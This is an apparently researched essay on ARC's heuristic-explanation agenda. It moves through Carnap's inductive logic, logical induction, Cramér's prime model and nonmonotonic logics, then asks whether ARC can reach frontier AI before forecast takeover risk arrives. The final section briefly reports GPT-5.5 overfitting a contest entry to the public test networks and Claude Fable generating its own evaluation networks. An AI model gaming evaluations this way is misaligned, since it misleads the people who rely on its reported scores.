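Nelson Goodman made the dependence on vocabulary much harder to accept. Choose some future time t. An object is "grue" if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In a language whose only predicate is "green", after three green emeralds the next one is green with probability 4/5. In a language whose only predicate is "grue", after the same three emeralds the next one is grue with probability 4/5, so if nobody examines it before t, it is blue with probability 4/5.

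The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that is not enough to dismiss the word as artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the opposite combination, would need to mention a time to define "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap answered that the choice of language is a practical question that comes before inductive logic. That is reasonable, but the formula then works only after somebody has decided which words describe the world well.

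Hilary Putnam's 1963 objection applies to any method of prediction that a computer could carry out. Suppose each swan in an endless line is black if the method gives it a probability of at least 1/2 of being white, and white otherwise. Carnap's rule gives the first swan a probability of 1/2 of being white, so that swan is black. The rule then gives 1/3, so the second is white. It goes on to give 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the swans alternate between black and white forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but Carnap's rule never gives the next swan's actual color a probability above 1/2.

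Carnap's rule fails here because it ignores the order of the observations. One could add a test for alternation, but the same recipe would then produce a pattern that defeats the improved method. The pattern that defeats a computable method is always computable too, so no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a predictor that considers all the programs that might be producing the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It learns every computable pattern, but no computer can run it. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2018) examines whether this predictor escapes Putnam's argument. A later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), presents the approach as an attempt to satisfy two plausible computability requirements at once, and uses a generalized form of Putnam's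 argument to show that the attempt fails.

Carnap replied to Putnam with a more modest claim, that a scientist's method may depend on which hypotheses people have proposed. Putnam himself had shown that such a method can learn any true pattern that somebody has proposed. The method then relies partly on people to think of the right hypotheses, rather than on logic alone.

Much of the mathematics from these attempts is still in use. Carnap required that it make no difference which particular swans one has seen. Bruno de Finetti had studied the same condition under the name exchangeability. He proved that anyone who assumes it of an endless series of observations must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown frequency, which the observations gradually reveal. Bayesian statisticians still use this result. They usually treat exchangeability as an assumption about a particular kind of data,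 while Carnap regarded his condition as a requirement of reason.

The hope that logic would single out one correct set of starting probabilities did not survive, and Carnap gradually gave it up. In 1952 he replaced his rule with a continuous range of rules that learn from experience at different speeds, and his last papers allowed still more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with machine learning results suggesting that every reasonable method of induction depends on assumptions and fails where they are false.

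### Uncertainty about theorems

Carnap's logic and ordinary Bayesian methods cannot express doubt about the result of a computation, which is the kind of doubt ARC cares about. A theorem of arithmetic is true in every situation where the axioms are true, so it must be at least as probable as they are. Someone who is certain of the axioms therefore has to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who wanted to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory.

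Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), which counts as possible whatever a person does not know to be false, even if it is logically impossible. Someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, but has not put the two together can then give B a probability below 1 without being irrational. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) requires the laws of probability to hold only within a limited collection of sentences, and only as far as a limited amount of deduction can show. A reasoner could then be 10% confident that a large number is prime, even though a long enough calculation would settle the matter. These proposals explain how doubt about a theorem can be reasonable, but they give much less guidance on how to arrive at an accurate probability.

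The most ambitious later attempt came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarize it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* with an analogy to a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Another program proves more and more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

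The criterion is strong because a trader can profit from any lasting mistake in the prices. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in statements of the form "this remote digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents, when one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells these shares earns an average of five cents on each. To avoid endless losses, the reasoner has to lower the price to about ten cents, unless some quick method predicts the digits better.

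Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists and that several good properties follow from the criterion alone. For any list of theorems that a computer can generate quickly, the prices approach $1, even if proving each theorem takes far longer. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor can also price statements about its own prices. For statements of the form "this statement's price today is below 50 cents", the price settles at about 50 cents, because the inductor would lose money by pricing them clearly higher or lower.

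That last case resembles Putnam's construction, but logical induction avoids Putnam's conclusion because its guarantee is weaker. A logical inductor only has to do well against traders that run faster than it does. Some pattern still defeats it, but no trader can calculate that pattern in polynomial time.

The algorithm in the proof is slow. It simulates a growing list of traders and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined orders could not make a significant profit. It has to consider the possible combinations of true and false among the statements on sale, and 300 statements allow about 10⁹⁰. The guarantees also concern only the long run, so a logical inductor whose first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense would still be a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the work, compares the algorithm with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor,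 not with efficient methods of approximate inference.

Even a fast logical inductor would not give ARC what it wants. Traders who have made money in the past have more influence on its prices, so a good price comes from a good track record, which is the kind of evidence ARC is trying not to rely on.

### A model of the primes

Number theorists have meanwhile kept using heuristic arguments without a formal system, and have corrected some of them. One correction took half a century. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér modeled the primes as a random set that includes each whole number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others.

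*Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) describes the model's successes and failures. The model gives the correct number of primes up to x, to within a typical error of about √x. For the real primes, an error of that size is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that if the hypothesis is true, the model is also right about intervals somewhat longer than √x.

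The model also makes a prediction about much shorter intervals. Near 10¹⁰⁰, about one number in 230 is prime, so an interval of length (ln x)³, which is about 12.2 million there, should contain about 53,000 primes. The count varies randomly, but the variation shrinks relative to the expected count as x grows. Under the model, even the most unusual interval of this length should eventually have a count within 1% of the expected one, then within 0.1%, and so on. The same should hold for any power of ln x above 2.

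In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the primes. For any power of the logarithm, infinitely many intervals of that length contain too many primes by some fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain too few. Cramér's model gives this result a probability of zero.

The cause is the small primes. Every prime other than 2, 3 and 5 leaves a remainder of 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29 when divided by 30. Three of the seven numbers from 30m + 7 to 30m + 13 can therefore be prime, but only one of the seven from 30m + 24 to 30m + 30 can, and Cramér's model does not account for this difference.

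Maier showed that such differences never quite average out, even over an interval of millions. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to some limit, and let the rows of a table be many intervals of equal length, each starting just after a different multiple of Q. Two numbers in the same column differ by a multiple of Q, so either all the numbers in a column share a factor with Q, and practically none are prime, or none of them do. A theorem about evenly spaced numbers shows that the primes are spread almost equally over the columns whose numbers share no factor with Q. The average number of primes in a row therefore depends on how many of these columns there are. For some interval lengths there are slightly more than one would expect if divisibility by different small primes were independent, and for others there are slightly fewer. In either case, some row must deviate from the expected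 number of primes at least as much as the average does.

Andrew Granville repaired the model by accounting for small primes before assigning probabilities. For numbers near x, he discarded every number with a prime factor up to a limit slightly smaller than ln x, and raised the probability for the rest to compensate. If the limit were 5, only 8 numbers in 30 would remain, and near 10¹⁰⁰ each would be prime with probability 3.75/230 instead of 1/230. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) explains that a model of this kind still gives the right number of primes overall and accurately predicts pairs and larger groups. Banks and colleagues state that Granville's model produces the uneven intervals that Maier found.

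The new model of the primes shows how a heuristic argument can improve. Mathematicians still assumed independence except where they knew of a connection. The new model explains why the old one failed while keeping its successes. The same repair applies elsewhere, since Granville and Kannan Soundararajan extended Maier's result to a broad class of other sequences.

The history is less encouraging about how errors are found. Everyone knew from the start that Cramér's model allows even numbers to be prime, and G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already corrected for small primes in their 1923 estimates for pairs of primes. It still took 49 years to discover that the flaw mattered for these intervals, and the question was settled by a proof rather than a better heuristic argument. Calculation would hardly have helped, because the deviations in Maier's construction are "extremely small", according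 to *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026). Atle Selberg had also shown that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, Cramér's prediction holds for almost every starting point, so anyone who tested it on randomly chosen intervals would have found that it worked.

In longer intervals the model seems to fail in another way. *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes* (2018) describes a conjecture that the model overstates how much the number of primes varies, by a factor of about two when the interval is as long as the square root of the numbers in it. If so, the primes in these intervals are spread more evenly than the model predicts, whereas those in Maier's intervals are spread less evenly.

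The repaired models also depend on a choice that independence alone cannot justify. A number below x is prime if no prime up to √x divides it. If divisibility by each of these primes were independent, the density of primes near x would be 1.12/ln x, which is 12% too high. Banks and colleagues propose a model that instead removes multiples of primes up to about x⁰·⁵⁶, because this cutoff gives the density that mathematicians have already proved. Hardy and Littlewood had noticed the difficulty and concluded, "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics." The cutoff could be adjusted because the density of primes was already known, but on a question without a proven answer, nobody would have known that the natural cutoff of √x was wrong.

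Cramér's model suggests that the largest gap between consecutive primes up to x is about (ln x)², while Granville's suggests at least 1.12 times that. The largest ratio of a gap to (ln x)² found up to 10¹⁸ is 0.92, after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. That is closer to the prediction of Cramér's model, which has a known flaw, though the numbers may be too small to show the difference. Banks and colleagues' prediction depends on an unsolved problem about how few numbers can remain in an interval after removing multiples of small primes. They also prove that if certain functions related to the primes have "exceptional zeros", which most mathematicians doubt, the largest gaps in their model would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of (ln x)².

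## What became of formal logics for reasoning with exceptions?

Mathematicians had to withdraw some conclusions drawn from Cramér's model once Maier showed that it was wrong about short intervals. Everyday reasoning often works like this. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that it can fly, then take that back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. Ordinary logic cannot represent it, because adding axioms never removes a conclusion that already followed.

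Around 1980, AI researchers built several "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. According to John Pollock's survey *Defeasible Reasoning*, they did not know that philosophers had been writing about such reasoning since the 1950s. Their project is closer to ARC's than Carnap's was, because a heuristic argument can also be overturned by a better one.

### Birds, penguins and Quakers

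Raymond Reiter proposed one of the best known of these logics in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979). Its basic unit is the default rule, which has three parts:

- Prerequisite: x is a bird.
- Justification: it is consistent to suppose that x can fly.
- Consequent: x can fly.

In Reiter's default logic, anyone who believes a rule's prerequisite, and nothing that contradicts its justification, may conclude its consequent. Reiter regarded such conclusions as beliefs that later observations might overturn.

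An extension is a complete set of beliefs that fits the facts and the default rules. A set E is an extension if it contains exactly the conclusions that can be drawn from the facts using ordinary logic and any default rule whose justification E does not contradict. If the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, there is one extension, and in it Tweety can fly. Adding the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin can fly blocks the default rule, so in the new extension Tweety cannot fly.

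Rules can also conflict. If "penguins can't fly" is itself only a default, the theory has two extensions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which he doesn't. Poole's *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985) proposed following the more specific rule, here the one about penguins. This doesn't settle the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and neither rule is more specific, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986) accepts only what is true in every extension, which leaves Nixon's pacifism undecided. That seems right for Nixon, but it means that a theory with several extensions usually supports only weak conclusions.

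John McCarthy's circumscription reaches similar results in another way. A bird flies unless it is abnormal, and an extra axiom limits abnormality to the cases that the other axioms require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, we presume that a situation contains no more oddities than our knowledge of it requires. The models are the possible situations that satisfy the axioms. A model is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and matches it on everything else. The conclusions of circumscription are the statements that are true in every minimal model.

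### Load, wait, shoot

Researchers hoped these logics would solve the frame problem, which is how to state what does not change when something happens. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is still awake, but ordinary logic needs an axiom to infer this, and another for nearly every pair of a fact and an event. Researchers expected a single default, that facts persist unless something abnormal happens, to replace all these axioms.

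Hanks and McDermott tried this default on a short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. They wrote four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. The gun is loaded after somebody loads it.
3. If somebody shoots the person with a loaded gun, the person dies, and the shot is abnormal for the fact "the person is alive".
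4. A fact stays true through an event unless the event is abnormal for that fact.

Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected ending. Nothing abnormal happens during the wait, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person. The death is then the only abnormality in the story.

But one can also work backwards. Suppose the shot is not abnormal, so the person survives it. By the third axiom, the gun was not loaded at the time of the shot. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it. This story also has one abnormality.

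| Moment | Expected story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| After waiting | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |

Every story contains an abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded, the shot itself is abnormal. Both models are therefore minimal, and circumscription can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic and in a third logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and changing how they represented time made no difference. The conflict comes from a single sensible rule, whereas the Nixon example has two rules that openly contradict each other.

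Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the story in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer. But this rule would still treat the gun as loaded if several years passed between the wait and the shot, when it would be reasonable to think that it no longer was. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that users could specify which abnormalities to avoid first. Hanks and McDermott objected that somebody then has to work out the right preference for each kind of problem before writing it in logic. In their words, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around."

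Many other solutions followed. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Baker and Ginsberg argued that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. In 1991 Reiter showed that ordinary logic can handle a large class of these problems if someone lists, for each fact, every event that can make it true or false. Researchers solved the puzzle, but only by adding knowledge about events and time that the original logics were supposed to do without.

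### McDermott gives up

McDermott went further in *A critique of pure reason* (1987). He criticized Patrick Hayes's 1978 proposal for an all-out effort to write down commonsense knowledge in logic. McDermott had spent years on such work himself, but he now argued that progress was slow because very few interesting inferences are deductions. The journal *Computational Intelligence* published his paper with replies from other researchers.

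Jon Doyle, who had developed the third logic with McDermott, largely agreed with him. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Doyle argued that most valid deductions are a waste of time, so an agent's choice of inferences must depend on its goals as well as its beliefs. He proposed treating a default as a preference for making an assumption. But he thought McDermott was wrong to give up on specifying knowledge before writing programs. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), Bobrow and Stefik compared McDermott to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but still wants to believe in him, and thought his critique didn't go far enough.

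McCarthy remained optimistic, though he expected the problems to take a long time. He thought it didn't matter whether people reason by deduction, as long as deduction could usefully do the same work. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he agreed that Hayes's project was on the wrong track, but his objection was to how Hayes described space and time. The debate shows that some of the people who knew these systems best no longer thought a small addition to logic would capture common sense, though it doesn't show that formal logic was useless for AI.

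### The price of checking for exceptions

These logics were also slow. Peter Mott's review *Default non-monotonic logic* describes them as logics that exploit failure to prove. Before applying the rule about birds, one has to show that the theory doesn't prove that Tweety can't fly. In first-order logic, which can talk about all birds at once, no program can do this in general, because a search for a proof may never end. For the same reason, no program can list all the conclusions of every default theory.

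The simplest version, which handles only a fixed list of true-or-false statements, avoids this problem but is still hard. A hundred people who are all both Quakers and Republicans are enough to produce 2¹⁰⁰ extensions, about 10³⁰. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a statement is true in every extension is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ. As far as anyone knows, such problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step, though that computer could easily handle ordinary logic with the same list of statements. Thomas Eiter and Gottlob soon showed that circumscription is equally hard. People jump to conclusions to save effort, but formal systems for doing so took more computation than ordinary deduction.

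ARC's estimator avoids this difficulty because it can presume independence without checking that no argument against independence exists. The difficulty moves to finding explanations, which may also be infeasible, but Gottlob's result doesn't apply to that search.

### What survived

In 1988, Lifschitz and Michael Gelfond kept the central idea but restricted the language to programs made of simple rules, such as "x flies if x is a bird and nothing shows that x is abnormal." They defined "stable models" for these programs, with a test much like Reiter's test for an extension. Deciding whether a program with a fixed list of statements has a stable model is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it quickly for large programs.

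Stable models became the basis of answer set programming. A user writes a program describing the requirements for, say, a work schedule, and each stable model of the program is a schedule that meets them. Researchers used the method to build a system that helped Space Shuttle flight controllers plan around equipment failures. Having several models was a problem in the Yale shooting example, but it is useful here because any valid schedule will do.

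Pollock had worked on the philosophical side since the 1960s. In one of his examples, an object's looking red is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. He distinguished two ways to defeat such a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a reliable witness who says that the object is white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. If a red lamp is shining on the object, its red appearance is no longer evidence of its color, though the object might still be red.

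In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a framework that ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. Suppose argument A is that Tweety can fly because he is a bird, B is that he can't because he is a penguin, and C is that he is a parrot the zoo mislabeled. C attacks B, and B attacks A. Since C defeats B, one can accept both A and C. Dung showed that Reiter's logic and one of Pollock's systems are special cases of his framework, and it became the basis for much research on automated argument. But it cannot settle the Nixon case, where two arguments attack each other and one can accept either or neither.

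Many AI researchers moved to probabilistic networks, which Judea Pearl's 1988 book helped to popularize. These networks have an arrow from each event to those that depend directly on it, and a table of probabilities for each event. Suppose that a gun stays loaded through a wait with probability 0.99 and that a shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.95. The probability that the person dies is then about 0.94. The absurd story, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, is still possible but has a probability of only 0.01. Somebody has to supply the numbers and the arrows, or learn them from data, and exact calculation in large networks can be infeasible.

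### Combining heuristic arguments

ARC needs a way to combine arguments that point in different directions. Numbers make this easier than it was for Reiter, as Christiano and colleagues showed with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, a simple estimate treats "this number is a sum of two fourth powers" and "this number is a fourth power" as independent, and gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Four further arguments change the estimate:

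- Checking one small case lowers it to 2.3%.
- Every solution gives larger ones by multiplying a, b and c by the same number. Allowing for this lowers it to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
- A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

These arguments can be used together, because each corrects the estimate produced by the others, just as accounting for small primes corrected the estimate for twin primes.

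The case n = 3 is more like Tweety. The simple estimate gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist, but a search up to a million finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

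Other arguments are harder to combine. Suppose every road between some cities has a weight, and a round trip's weight is the product of its roads' weights. The task is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit each city once. Such a trip leaves and enters every city once, so one can base an estimate on either the roads leaving each city or the roads entering it. If some weights are negative, the two estimates can have different signs.

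Christiano and colleagues combined the outgoing and incoming estimates by presuming independence again. If all the weights are positive and the estimates are 100 from the crude method, 50 from the outgoing roads and 40 from the incoming roads, the combined estimate is 50 × 40 / 100 = 20. This often works well, but it can be much worse than the crude estimate when a few roads carry most of the weight. The method treats roads as picked at random in proportion to their weights, and picking the same road twice breaks both requirements at once, so they are not independent. Multiplying by the estimated probability that no road repeats usually fixes this. But people had to find the connection themselves, as Shoham had to work out that abnormalities should come late.

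A general estimator would have to make such corrections by rule. The best candidate in 2022 was cumulant propagation, an early form of the method that ARC now uses on random networks. It satisfied five of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues wanted. The exception was respect for proofs, which requires that an estimator never give a negative estimate for a quantity when it has a proof that the quantity can't be negative.

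Their example has three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The estimator has to find the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives:

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z)

Cumulant propagation treats the unknown covariance as zero, so it gives −1.2 for the average of a square. Rounding this up to zero would break the requirement that the estimate of a sum equal the sum of the estimates of its terms, because those estimates would still add up to −1.2.

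The mistake is using zero as the default for Cov(X, Z), which must be at least 0.62 given the other two covariances. Reiter's rules would have required a consistency check first, the step that made his logic so slow. In this case, a better default is easy to compute as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. But when the missing information concerns relationships among many variables, Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient replacement.

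ARC has since added requirements to the list as well as dropped some from its priorities. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it predicts that its estimates of some kind of quantity will be 10% too low on average, it should already have raised them.

Even an ideal estimator could be misled by true arguments. If A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, a proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate of their sum from 0 to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so someone who reveals only A can move the estimate away from the true value. This is one reason it matters how ARC searches for explanations as well as how it combines them.

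### How much the precedents should count

ARC has one great advantage over the logicians of the 1980s: it can test its methods numerically. Hanks and McDermott complained that researchers had mostly studied these logics' technical details without trying them on practical problems. When Hanks and McDermott tried one themselves, they could judge the result only by their intuition about a story. ARC can run a random network billions of times and measure how far off its estimate is. Such tests can also show that a flawed method is useful. Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate for a square, yet its later versions beat sampling on many wide random networks. ARC may therefore never need an estimator with all six properties.

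The test can't provide a method where none is known. Sampling did better than ARC's kind of method on the deep networks in the 2026 contest. Random networks also contain no learned structure, so an estimator that passes on them may still fail on a trained network, just as default logic handled the example of Tweety the bird but failed on the Yale shooting problem.

The precedents also include successes. Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 gave probability an exact foundation that almost everyone accepts, and formal proof succeeded too. In both, people choose the assumptions and then work out what follows from them. The attempts that fell short of their original aims were meant to supply the assumptions as well. Carnap wanted to derive them from the form of a language, and the default logicians from a general preference for normality. Even logical induction, which met its own criterion, does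 not provide accurate estimates in practical time.

On this reading, the precedents weigh heavily against the 2022 goal of a single estimator that could judge heuristic arguments from all of mathematics. They weigh less against ARC's work on random networks, where it is already clear from how the weights are drawn which independence assumptions are reasonable. Trained networks fall in between. ARC needs advice to replace the assumptions that training has made false, and it hopes to get it by watching training, a source of information that neither Carnap nor Reiter had. This approach is untested, so the precedents should moderately lower confidence in this part of the plan.

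Researchers took several years to try default logic on a story with three events. ARC has already set itself a small problem of this kind, a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a list. ARC's success or failure there will be better evidence than any of these precedents.

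## Can the work reach real AI systems in time?

Even a complete account of ARC's 432-parameter network would not explain a language model with a trillion parameters. Critics complain that ARC's work is too abstract to apply to real systems and has moved too slowly to reach them before they become dangerous. The complaints are connected, because the more steps ARC has left, the faster it must work to finish in time.

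### From random networks to a chatbot

At least four steps separate ARC's results from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. This is how far ARC has got with each, going by the Mike's-Eye View and *Competing with sampling*:

| Step | What ARC has | ARC's own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, the networks behind language models | Estimators for random MLPs only | A possible shorter-term project |
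| Trained weights | Explanations of networks with 10 and 32 parameters | No non-trivial case of using learned structure that it fully understands |
| Real data | A worked example with one unknown mean | "Very little time" spent on it |
| A definition of good behavior | Rough ideas | The "most neglected" part of the agenda |

By this account, ARC has barely begun to work on real data or to define good behavior. It has started on trained weights, but mostly in simplified settings. Neyman calls its two-layer networks a fairly narrow setting, and ARC would still have to extend that work to networks with more layers and ordinary widths, to other kinds of input, and to training that changes every weight.

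Neyman expects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder than MLPs. Reusing weights lets a recurrent network carry out any computation, so interesting structure can arise by chance far more often in a random recurrent network than in a random MLP.

ARC works at such an abstract level because an estimator that worked for every program, given a short enough explanation, would work for every network architecture. Any network can be written as a program that consists of its weights and a fixed set of instructions for using them, so the program is hardly longer than the weights. Neyman thinks an estimator for random recurrent networks could be major progress towards this general estimator. If so, the abstract approach might take less time than handling each new design separately. But nobody has such an estimator. For random programs, where the estimator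 receives no explanation, it would have to search for structure by itself and become more accurate on every program as its computing time increased. Neyman calls the claim that one exists "arguably bold".

Matolcsi used to compare ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic from both shores. The mathematicians and experimenters were laying bricks in Liverpool, studying loosely related questions in tiny networks. The conceptual researchers were paving the road in New York, working out how to use heuristic explanations, though nobody knew what they would look like. He added that his colleagues were less pessimistic about the gap, and that most of ARC's daily work was empirical.

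It's hard to find an intermediate step between simple networks and language models. A commenter suggested that chess programs might be one. Christiano replied that chess avoids some of the problems of unknown inputs, but that explaining a chess network would probably be just as hard as explaining a language model. If so, chess would be a good test of the method, but not an easier one.

Matolcsi set a more modest milestone. He said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for realistic cases. ARC has not reached this milestone, since its researchers have explained only their two smallest examples, largely by hand.

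### ARC's forecasts and what happened

In December 2022, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's plan into three tasks: defining an explanation formally, finding explanations for a model's behavior, and checking whether a particular output happened because of the usual explanation. ARC had some intuition for why it should be possible to define explanations and check outputs against them, and expected significant progress on both within six months. It had no simple argument that finding explanations was feasible. It planned to spend about 30% of its effort on that task, partly because the search would be easier to discuss once ARC had a definition.

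The forecast was too optimistic. ARC proposed new requirements for estimators in 2024 and published the computational no-coincidence conjecture in February 2025. But it had set aside the general formal language by the time Matolcsi left in January 2025. He wrote that for much of what ARC wanted to build, "currently we have close to nothing", and that nobody knew the specifics of what it should look like. ARC has also deprioritized the checking task, mechanistic anomaly detection, while it tries to understand why models perform well. In 2022, it considered understanding why models perform well the riskiest task, and it expected much of what it has since set aside to go well.

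The plan was also unclear within ARC. Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of it soon after he joined in October 2023. He kept putting this off because he could not describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, and he blames himself for part of ARC's silence in those years. He may have misunderstood them, but Christiano has since said that ARC had no clear view in 2025 of how an explanation search would divide its effort, so at least some of the confusion came from the plan itself.

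ARC's record improved once it had a narrower goal. Late in 2025 Neyman wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He credited ARC's decision to compete with sampling. He also said that ARC hoped to publish several unfinished results within months, a forecast outsiders could check. One was a method for estimating what share of all directions lie on the correct side of each of several random planes. Another was the estimator for random MLPs, for which ARC had only a sketch of a proof. ARC had published work on both by the time it opened its contest in May 2026, and Wu and colleagues supplied the full proof for MLPs.

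This record suggests that ARC forecasts badly when it can't yet say exactly what it is trying to produce, and better when it can. But one kept promise is weak evidence, especially since ARC made it when most of the work was already done. Setting stalled problems aside also makes progress on the rest look faster.

The delay shows that ARC's estimates are unreliable for the parts of the work it has not yet stated precisely, which include most of the steps in the table. The original tasks may still be possible. ARC has changed its approach since 2022 and had spent only about 15 months on the current one when Winer described it in 2026.

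### How much time is left?

ARC's progress matters only if it comes before AI systems that existing methods can't control. In Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 podcast interview, Christiano gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. His forecasts are now much shorter, and other forecasts from 2026 vary widely:

- August: Greenblatt told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that he expected AI to automate AI research and development fully around 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that beats all humans on the job was around 2033.
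- October: Christiano told reporters there was a real chance that within 6 to 18 months AI systems would exist that humanity could hardly defeat if they fought for control, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026).
- November: Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. The figure is Patel's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.
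- Late 2026: Patel himself predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

These forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. They also depend on how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR published an assessment of this speedup at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) summarized it by saying that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor "twice as fast as a year ago".

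ARC took more than four years to get from the ELK report to a proved estimator for random MLPs. Under Greenblatt's forecast, it would have roughly the same amount of time to handle trained weights, transformers, real data and a definition of good behavior. Under Christiano's, it might have one year. Winer expects it to be years before ARC can test any technique for choosing what to align a model to, so at its past speed ARC would be far too late if Christiano is right.

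Christiano, who runs ARC, told reporters that he doubted he would be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slowed AI down. In his November lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high and argued that developers may need to slow down or stop. A slowdown would help ARC, but he has written that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very difficult and is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

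### Could AI do the mathematics?

ARC is responding to the shortage of time by having AI do more of the work. Christiano says its researchers already use AI extensively, and in 2026 he advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools, get access to models and computing power, and automate ARC's research as quickly as possible. An OpenAI model has already found the counterexample to one of ARC's conjectures about beating sampling.

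Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge have tried something similar. One wrote that language models did almost all the research for a Phase 1 entry, including the ideas and the experiments. In the warm-up round, the contestant asked GPT-5.5 to improve ARC's own third-order cumulant method. When the score suddenly improved, a second model checked the work and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. Later, Claude Fable directed a group of GPT agents and suggested ideas. When it also began generating its own test networks, the contestant banned using them for evaluation.

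The models ruled out 69 research directions and recorded a measurement or argument against each. In the contestant's tests, the entry's methods scored about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. But the entry's methods were also forms of sampling, and the best purely analytic alternative had about 17 times as much error. Claude wrote half of the contestant's report. It disclosed a mistake in its own calculations that had reversed at least one verdict, and it advised treating its figures as unverified until someone recalculated them.

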